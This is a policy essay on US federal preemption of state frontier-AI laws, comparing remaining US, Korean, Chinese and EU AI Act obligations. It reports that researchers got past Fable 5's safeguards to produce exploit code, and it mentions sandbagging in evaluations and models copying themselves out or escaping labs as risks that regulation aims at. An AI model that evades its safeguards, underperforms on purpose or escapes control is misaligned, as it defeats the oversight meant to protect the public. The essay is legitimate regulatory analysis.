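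Bullock is right that a federal regulator could do things that California and Illinois cannot. But that is a reason to impose federal duties, not to preempt state laws. Congress could fund CAISI, license auditors and leave SB 53 in force. Bullock treats preemption as a concession to win Republican votes, and whether it is worth making depends on who controls Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

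Obernolte and Trahan soon narrowed their clause. The draft's frontier provisions were introduced as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post that welcomed the new bill. Under the Act, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Laws protecting minors would survive, as would rules for businesses and people who use AI.

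This addressed much of Bullock's complaint about breadth but less of his worry about future laws, because states could not have strengthened their rules on these subjects and the summary gives no end date for the bar.

The word "new" also makes it unclear whether the clause would preempt existing laws. Read literally, it would leave SB 53 in force and stop California from adding to it. But the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, which suggests that their duties would go too. A court would look first at the clause in the bill itself. A reader of any similar proposal should check whether it preempts existing laws, future ones or both.

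The federal duties increased with a developer's revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer would have had to publish a transparency report for a new model and report critical safety incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed a safety framework and an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have had to retain a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

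The bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the three state frontier laws lack. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, with the option of renewal, and violations could have cost $10 million a day. The bill would have narrowed some existing federal powers, since no other federal official could have restricted a frontier model over such a risk.

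Premise 2 clearly fails here, though perhaps not from the first day. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a compliant framework and arrange their first audit. Federal laws take effect when the president signs them unless they provide otherwise. If the preemption clause had cancelled existing state duties at once, developers could have gone up to a year without any American duty to publish a safety framework, while the EU's rules continued to apply. Congress can avoid such a gap by adding one sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

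Other federal proposals have set weaker terms for developers. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The Next Web reported the same month that the draft would override some state laws and that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the wording. Premise 2 depends on whether developers would still owe the government the kind of reports, audits or precautions that states now require, so a weak federal power to block models does not make it true by itself.

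### The turn toward a federal floor

By September the Senate was working on its own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce it within a week. The report does not show how the bill would treat state law, which is what matters for premise 1. The bill was not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in early December.

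Safety groups tried to influence the Senate's text. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many allies, from the Future of Life Institute to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that leaves states free to add more. They wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". Bullock had been willing to give up the three frontier laws for a good enough federal one, but these groups asked Congress for a federal law without giving up the state laws.

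The current bills largely follow the groups' positions on state law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps outside evaluators and a power to block dangerous models. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so its duties still concern evaluation and disclosure more than meeting a required level of safety. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version.

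Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

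Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Most of the proposal's duties would start only after 18 months. That delay is a weakness, but the EU would not be the only binding regulator in the meantime, because the state laws would continue to apply.

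A floor makes both premises false, and the EU would be one of several binding regulators.

### How likely is bare preemption after the 2026 elections?

The 2025 moratorium fully met the argument's condition, and the White House's March 2026 request would have met it if Congress had enacted it without adding duties. The June draft and the July bill met half of it. None of the three current bills would leave the EU as the only regulator.

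The November elections made bare preemption even less likely. Republicans tried to pass the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an ordinary bill generally needs 60 votes. They lose that option when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The current Congress has only a few weeks left, and its Senate has already rejected the moratorium almost unanimously.

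Democrats cannot simply enact a floor either, because President Trump can veto it and his administration has asked for preemption. If neither side compromises, the state laws remain and premise 1 is false. If they do compromise, the most likely deal is close to the July bill, with a federal ceiling in exchange for real federal duties. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, praised that bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), so a ceiling has some support in the incoming majority.

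A bill with no federal duties is therefore very unlikely before 2029. A compromise could more plausibly meet the argument's condition if negotiators kept the ceiling on state rules but weakened the federal duties until they required much less of developers than California law does now.

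## Which other binding rules would remain without the state laws

If a bill removed the three state frontier laws without replacing them, developers would still be subject to many other laws. People injured by a model could sue its developer, regulators could punish false safety claims, and the Commerce Department could restrict exports. South Korea and China also have their own AI rules. Premise 3, that no other binding rule covers the same risks, is false if it means that no other law could ever apply.

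To serve the same purpose as SB 53, one of these rules would have to bind developers, cover severe risks from frontier models, and apply before anyone gets hurt.

### Negligence and product liability

A company is liable for negligence if it fails to take reasonable care and the failure causes an injury it should have foreseen. This rule applies to AI developers even without an AI statute. If a model broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital could argue that a reasonable developer would have contained it better. Preemption bills usually do not preempt such claims.

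Product liability can be stricter, because a manufacturer can owe damages for a flawed unit even if it was careful. For flawed designs, however, courts in most states ask something close to whether the design was reasonable. Courts have also long doubted that software is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appellate ruling.

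Both kinds of claim bind developers and could cover a catastrophe, but a court normally hears them only after the harm. The prospect of a suit makes companies more careful in advance, but less so for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt a developer, it has no further financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion one.

Causation is another obstacle. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm and could have found the same information elsewhere. The plaintiff would also have to show what reasonable care means in an industry with few settled practices. The safety frameworks that state laws require companies to publish would help show this, since a jury could compare one developer's precautions with its competitors'. A bill that preempted the frontier laws while preserving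 negligence claims would make those claims harder to prove.

### Laws against deception

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can sue to stop them before anyone suffers physical harm. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over its claims about how rarely the software produced fabricated information. A frontier developer that lied to customers about its safety testing could face a similar case.

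The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has comparable power nationwide. It can also act against unfair practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury and demand information from companies it hasn't accused of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The commission could try a similar inquiry into catastrophic risk.

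For a first deceptive or unfair practice, the FTC usually obtains only an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. The commission has also become less interested in such cases. In December 2025 it set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, citing the administration's AI policy.

A bigger limit is that deception law mostly covers what companies choose to say. A developer that promises to pause training at a certain level of danger, and then doesn't, may have deceived its customers, but one that promises nothing has made no false promise to punish. SB 53 closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Without that duty, a cautious company lawyer might well advise publishing less.

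### What employees and investors can do

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. But as Bullock points out, a developer could create a serious danger without breaking any law. An employee who reported that danger would have much less protection. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect similar disclosures under federal law. If Congress preempted SB 53 without passing something like Grassley's bill, the employees best placed to warn the government would lose protection for reporting dangers that broke no law.

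Securities law forbids public and private companies from misleading investors about important facts. Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a frontier model's weights from Google or Meta might qualify. However, these rules cover a risk to the public only so far as it could cost shareholders money, and a company can comply by describing the risk without reducing it.

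### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026, the US government showed that it had a much faster and stronger power. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

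Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

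The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the controls were a last resort (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive abilities. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration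 of the exploit. The letter gave no details of the government's concern.

The controls ended in stages:

- June 23: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sues to overturn the order.
- June 26: a second letter lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, but does nothing for Fable 5.
- June 30: Lutnick writes that neither model needs a license any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
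- July 1: Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The company also said it would give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, report serious safeguard failures quickly, and supply computing power for joint research. These commitments are voluntary, and some continued existing work, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown it could take a product off the market.

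### Whether export law allowed the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off a product from every foreigner.

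The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology from military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadians.

A more basic problem is that using a model remotely may not be an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and users only send questions and receive answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as no underlying technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked the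 power to do this itself.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce could respond that access gives away the technology, because a foreign lab can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But under export rules, showing a program's object code (the version a computer runs) to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. The essay doubts that the possibility of distillation should count for more.

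Rozenshtein suggested that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers. Before the letter became public, he called the order's legal basis plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, called that basis novel and uncertain. Legion's suit could have settled the question, but Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court may never rule on the merits.

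### A power made for another purpose

Critics also objected that the government had used the wrong kind of law. Bullock wrote that export powers were not designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. The think tank CEPA called the order a "blunt kill switch" built on a mechanism meant for foreign adversaries. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process with clear technical grounds. The R Street Institute, which usually opposes AI regulation, asked whether the government could now shut down an American lab every time someone reported a vulnerability.

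These objections are a good reason for Congress to write a better law, but the order is still binding. Willful violations of the 2018 act carry up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. The June 12 order is strong evidence that Washington would still have binding power over frontier models after preemption.

Export controls are still a poor substitute for the state laws. They restrict foreigners' access, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans without repairing the flaw. Export law also offers little protection against an American who wants to build a weapon, or against a model that escapes from a lab where only Americans work.

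The order also created no continuing duty, and no developer could know in advance what would provoke a similar letter. The export rule that Commerce issued in November 2026 did not fill this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, among others. It also formally rescinds a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights under export control.

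### Voluntary testing under the June executive order

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed the much gentler Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary 30-day review would apply to those models before developers released them to other trusted partners.

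The order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. A legal essay at Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none. The program also tests only for cyber capabilities, so it leaves out biological weapons and most ways developers might lose control of a model.

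The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

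OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The order's promise not to require licenses means only that one section of the order creates no licensing power. It leaves export control law unchanged, so a developer can decline a voluntary test and still receive a binding letter. The think tank, which is generally critical of Trump, reads the promise more broadly and considers the June 12 letter a stark contradiction of it.

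This gives the government's requests force, but only for as long as a president wants to use it. The testing framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. President Biden had issued an order under a different law, the Defense Production Act, that made developers of the largest models report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A duty in a statute is harder to remove because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

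### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, is the clearest foreign exception to the claim that only the EU would have binding rules. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of very high-compute AI systems throughout their life cycle. They must also set up a system for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's, but under the implementing rules coverage also depends on how advanced a system is and how serious its risks are.

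The act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to Korean customers, so the act covers them, and its safety duties would apply to any of their models that met the criteria. When the law took effect, the press reported the ministry as saying that no existing model met the criteria. That may no longer be true, but outsiders can't easily check, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

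The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry could fine a company for neglecting the safety duties only after ordering it to comply and being disobeyed. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine therefore gives a developer almost no reason to follow a ministry order, though it might do so to protect its business in Korea.

### China

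China regulates generative AI more heavily than the United States does. Its main rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The requirements mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, and address catastrophic risk much less.

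In practice, these rules barely affect American frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their main models in mainland China, and the measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public there. If a Chinese company builds a chatbot on an American model with downloadable weights, the Chinese company must comply as the provider.

### A more exact version of premise 3

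The table compares the rules that would remain if Congress removed the state frontier laws.

| Rule | Binds American frontier developers? | Covers severe risks from frontier models? | Acts before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability | Yes | Yes, if a plaintiff can prove fault or a defect, and causation | Rarely, except as a deterrent |
| State consumer protection law | Yes | Mainly through false safety claims | Sometimes |
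| FTC Act | Yes, but a first violation rarely brings a fine | Mainly through false safety claims | Sometimes |
| General whistleblower law | Yes | Only where the danger involves a suspected violation of law | Sometimes |
| Securities law | Yes | Only risks that matter to investors | Sometimes |
| Export controls | Yes, though the legal basis for controlling remote access is doubtful | Only through foreigners' access | Yes, case by case |
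| Federal testing under Order 14409 | No | Cyber risks only | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, for models that meet its criteria | Yes | Yes, with tiny fines |
| China's generative AI rules | Not while they stay out of the Chinese market | Very little | Yes |

A defensible version of premise 3 is that, without the state laws, the EU may be the only regime with ongoing safety duties that are written for frontier models, apply before harm occurs, and carry large penalties. Export controls don't qualify because they create no ongoing duty. Liability applies only after harm occurs, and deception law was not written for frontier models. South Korea's law would qualify if its fines were larger.

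The condition about penalties also excludes the state laws. California's fines are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the EU's can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Under this definition, the EU is already the only binding regulator, and preemption would not change that. Preemption would, however, remove the only American law that makes developers plan for catastrophic risk and report on it before anything goes wrong. Without the condition about penalties, the state laws would count as binding and preemption would remove them, but South Korea would remain alongside the EU.

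## What EU law requires of American developers, and whether it is weak

Premise 4, that EU law binds American developers, is easy to confirm from the text of the AI Act, but it is harder to judge how much the law requires of them. The Act states its safety duties for frontier models in four short clauses and leaves most of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice, so critics who call the EU's rules weak usually mean the Code.

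### From training run to European launch

Suppose a company in San Francisco plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offer it to Europeans through a chatbot and an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. The same rule appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through an API, a web chatbot, a mobile app or a download. Free products also count.

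The company must first tell the Commission about the model. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, and this model would use thirty times as many. Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run starts. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before the company trains it.

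The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception. In its view, a model with dangerous abilities still poses systemic risk after its developer adds protections, and the developer must keep managing that risk. If the company never notifies the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and may fine the company.

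Article 53 requires the company to keep technical records on how it trained and tested the model, and to give them to the AI Office on request. The company must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk.

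A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, another law firm's copy of the relevant articles, states that the copyright rule applies wherever a model was trained, which would cover models that American developers train in the United States. Recitals guide judges but create no duties of their own, so a developer could still contest this in court.

Under Article 54, the company must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before launch. The representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Nothing in the article stops a company from appointing its own European subsidiary, so the representative need not be an independent check.

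The safety duties are in Article 55. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

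The second duty is the most demanding. The state laws mostly require a company to write, publish and follow a safety plan, whereas Article 55 requires the company to reduce the risk, regardless of what it promised in its plan.

However, that duty covers only systemic risks "at Union level". The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so a developer does not have to assess dangers specific to the United States for the AI Office. This limit matters little for the worst risks, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens people in both places, and safeguards trained into the model protect everyone who uses that version.

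The July 2026 amendments did not change the four safety duties, whose text the Future of Life Institute gives in *Article 55*. According to the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a category based on uses such as hiring, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies.

### What the Code's safety chapter asks for

Article 55 leaves open what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity or a sufficient evaluation. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to fill in such details, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

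In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The company in San Francisco would work through them roughly as follows.

1. Write a framework. This document explains how the company will assess and limit risk, and who is responsible for doing so. It must forecast when the company expects to build a model that reaches a higher level of danger than its existing ones. The company has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval.
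2. Identify the risks. Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes.
3. Analyze them. The company tests the model, works out how each kind of harm could come about, and estimates its likelihood and severity. The tests must draw out the model's full abilities and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.
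4. Decide what is acceptable. For each of the four main risks, the company sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the new model has not reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for mistakes. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
5. Mitigate. Safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them. Security must protect the weights against insiders and against outside criminals with the resources of about ten experienced professionals, several months and €1 million. The measures include encryption, background checks and isolated computing environments that keep a model from copying itself out.
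6. Report. By launch, the AI Office must have access to a model report that justifies the decision to proceed. The report includes test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify redactions.

After launch, the company monitors how people use the model and updates the report if the report's reasoning no longer holds. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. It must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

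### What happens to a company that refuses the Code

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet all its obligations under the Act. Following the Code also "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law, as the Code itself states.

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all the chapters relevant to them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meta were not on the list. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the Act.

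Four of the five main American developers have therefore accepted the safety chapter. Signing does not prove that they follow it. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the Code, but that was the company's own account.

The Commission has given companies reasons to sign the Code. It plans to focus on whether signatories follow it, and may count their commitments in their favor when setting fines. A company that refuses to sign has to explain how it complies with the law, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to test its models.

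Meta may still have gained something, because if it falls short of the Code, the European Commission must show that it broke the Act, whose wording leaves more room for argument. For example, signatories to the Code must report theft of a model's weights within five days. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment, but not theft. The Commission reads the Act's duty to report as covering stolen weights anyway, but its guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Meta could argue that it need not report a theft until it leads to one of the listed harms.

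The Commission could also approve the Code in a formal act that gives it "general validity" in the EU. The Act doesn't specify what that would mean for a company that had refused to sign. Official European technical standards should eventually replace the Code, and a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply.

### Developers set their own limits

The most serious complaint about the Code is that it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster and lists no abilities that a model must never have. Two developers could set different limits for the same danger and each conclude that its model was safe to release.

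A company also does not need the AI Office's approval before launching a model. It only has to file its model report by launch. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. By then, millions of people might be using the model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is much stricter in that it would require federal approval before release.

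A developer's discretion has limits. The developer must justify its tiers in writing to a regulator that sees the unredacted document. Its framework must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. If the framework falls short, the AI Office can find that the company has not followed the Code and ask whether it has met its duties under Article 55. Since August 2026 the Commission has had enforcement powers that go as far as recalling a model.

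xAI shows the difference this could make. Bullock saw no realistic way for California to demand more than the cursory framework that xAI published there. In Europe, xAI has promised measurable tiers with reasons for each, a safety margin, forecasts and named responsibilities. A framework as thin as the one Bullock described would probably fail those requirements. Whether xAI sent the AI Office something better is not public.

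The definition of "state of the art" has its own weakness, because it depends on what other developers are doing. It works well against a company that lags behind its competitors. But if competition led every developer to relax its limits at once, the AI Office would have to argue that the whole industry was below a standard based on the industry's own practice. It could still rely on the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks, but the text supporting its case would be less detailed.

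Much of the wording is also loose. Signatories must take "appropriate" measures and promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Commission was still working out what some of this meant 15 months after the Code came out. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the commitment on who in a company is responsible for risk. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist. It is a fair criticism that companies spent more than a year without this guidance. But a regulator that can keep refining vague terms may end up with stricter rules than it could have negotiated at the start.

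### When a developer can skip outside testing

The Code requires a company to have independent evaluators test a new model before launch, unless the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

A new frontier model should rarely qualify for the first exception. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Companies release flagship models because they are more capable than the last ones, so the exception is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions. The exception is generous in letting a model already on the market when the Code appeared serve as the safe comparison, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. That matters less each year as new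 models surpass those of early 2025.

The second exception is easier to abuse. A developer can satisfy it by searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly contacting any evaluators it finds, but it could discourage applicants by offering poor terms. The Code also requires evaluators to be financially independent of the developer, which narrows an already small field. The Commission has said it will consider the field's immaturity when enforcing the rules.

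A company that uses this exception must explain why in the model report and treat the lack of outside testing as a reason for more caution. The exception should also become harder to justify, because developers that already have testing agreements with CAISI would have trouble persuading the AI Office that nobody outside the company was competent to test their models for any of the main risks.

The Code also provides for outside testing after launch. Unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Illinois's outside audit is different from letting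 outsiders attack the model.

### A security duty that can lapse

An exemption that has received less attention is that the Code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But developers of downloadable models are close behind the leading American companies, so the commitment could stop applying to a frontier model fairly soon after its release.

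The exemption applies regardless of what a thief might learn from the stolen model about how its developer builds the next one. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity in such cases, but a signatory could argue that the Code shows what is adequate and requires no security measures here.

The minimum attacker that companies must plan for, ten professionals with €1 million, is also modest. That describes a capable criminal gang, and a foreign intelligence service could spend far more. Companies must also plan for "other expected threat actors," which ought to include foreign governments for the most valuable models. The Code lets each company decide which attackers it expects, and the AI Office would have to challenge a choice that looked too optimistic.

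### How the drafts changed

Developers contributed directly to the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited further feedback through several channels, including a survey and workshops for model providers. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that spring that these workshops gave large technology companies better access than anyone else. OpenAI, which later signed the Code, had lobbied the Commission for a weaker text.

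Some provisions did become softer. The second draft would have required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but in the third it was only a risk to consider. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers, but the final Code includes this only as an example of a healthy risk culture. It is hard to show that lobbying caused either change, since governments and researchers also commented on the drafts. The change on discrimination has little bearing on catastrophic risk, but the one on whistleblowers is relevant because employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own framework.

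Much of what survived was already familiar to the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading developers had adopted voluntarily. A company can abandon a voluntary practice when a competitor gets ahead, but a signatory to the Code that does so must explain itself to a regulator. Lobbyists also could not use the Code to rewrite Article 55, because the experts who drafted the Code had no power to change the Act.

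The finished chapter still includes several requirements that the state laws do not. A developer must notify the regulator around the start of training, arrange independent tests of the model, hand over its safety case without commercial redactions, and stop if it finds the risks unacceptable. The EU's rules can fairly be called weak compared with a licensing system or with what many safety advocates want, but not compared with SB 53.

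### What Americans would lose anyway

The EU's rules would not replace everything preemption removed, even if the AI Office enforced them perfectly. They exist to inform a European regulator, while the state laws do more to inform Americans.

The largest gap is in public disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and model reports, while signatories to the EU's Code need only publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information first. The full documents go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

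This secrecy lets a company tell the AI Office things it would never publish, such as how someone defeated its safeguards, and the office can judge the company's framework better with that information. American journalists, researchers and legislators could read any summaries that companies posted online for Europeans, but they could not check the office's judgment.

The gap is even wider for Meta, because Article 55 does not require it to publish anything about safety and it has not signed the Code, which would. EU law does require Meta to publish a summary of its training content. If Congress preempted SB 53 and the other state laws without replacing them, Meta could keep its safety framework private, and no American or European regulator could easily object.

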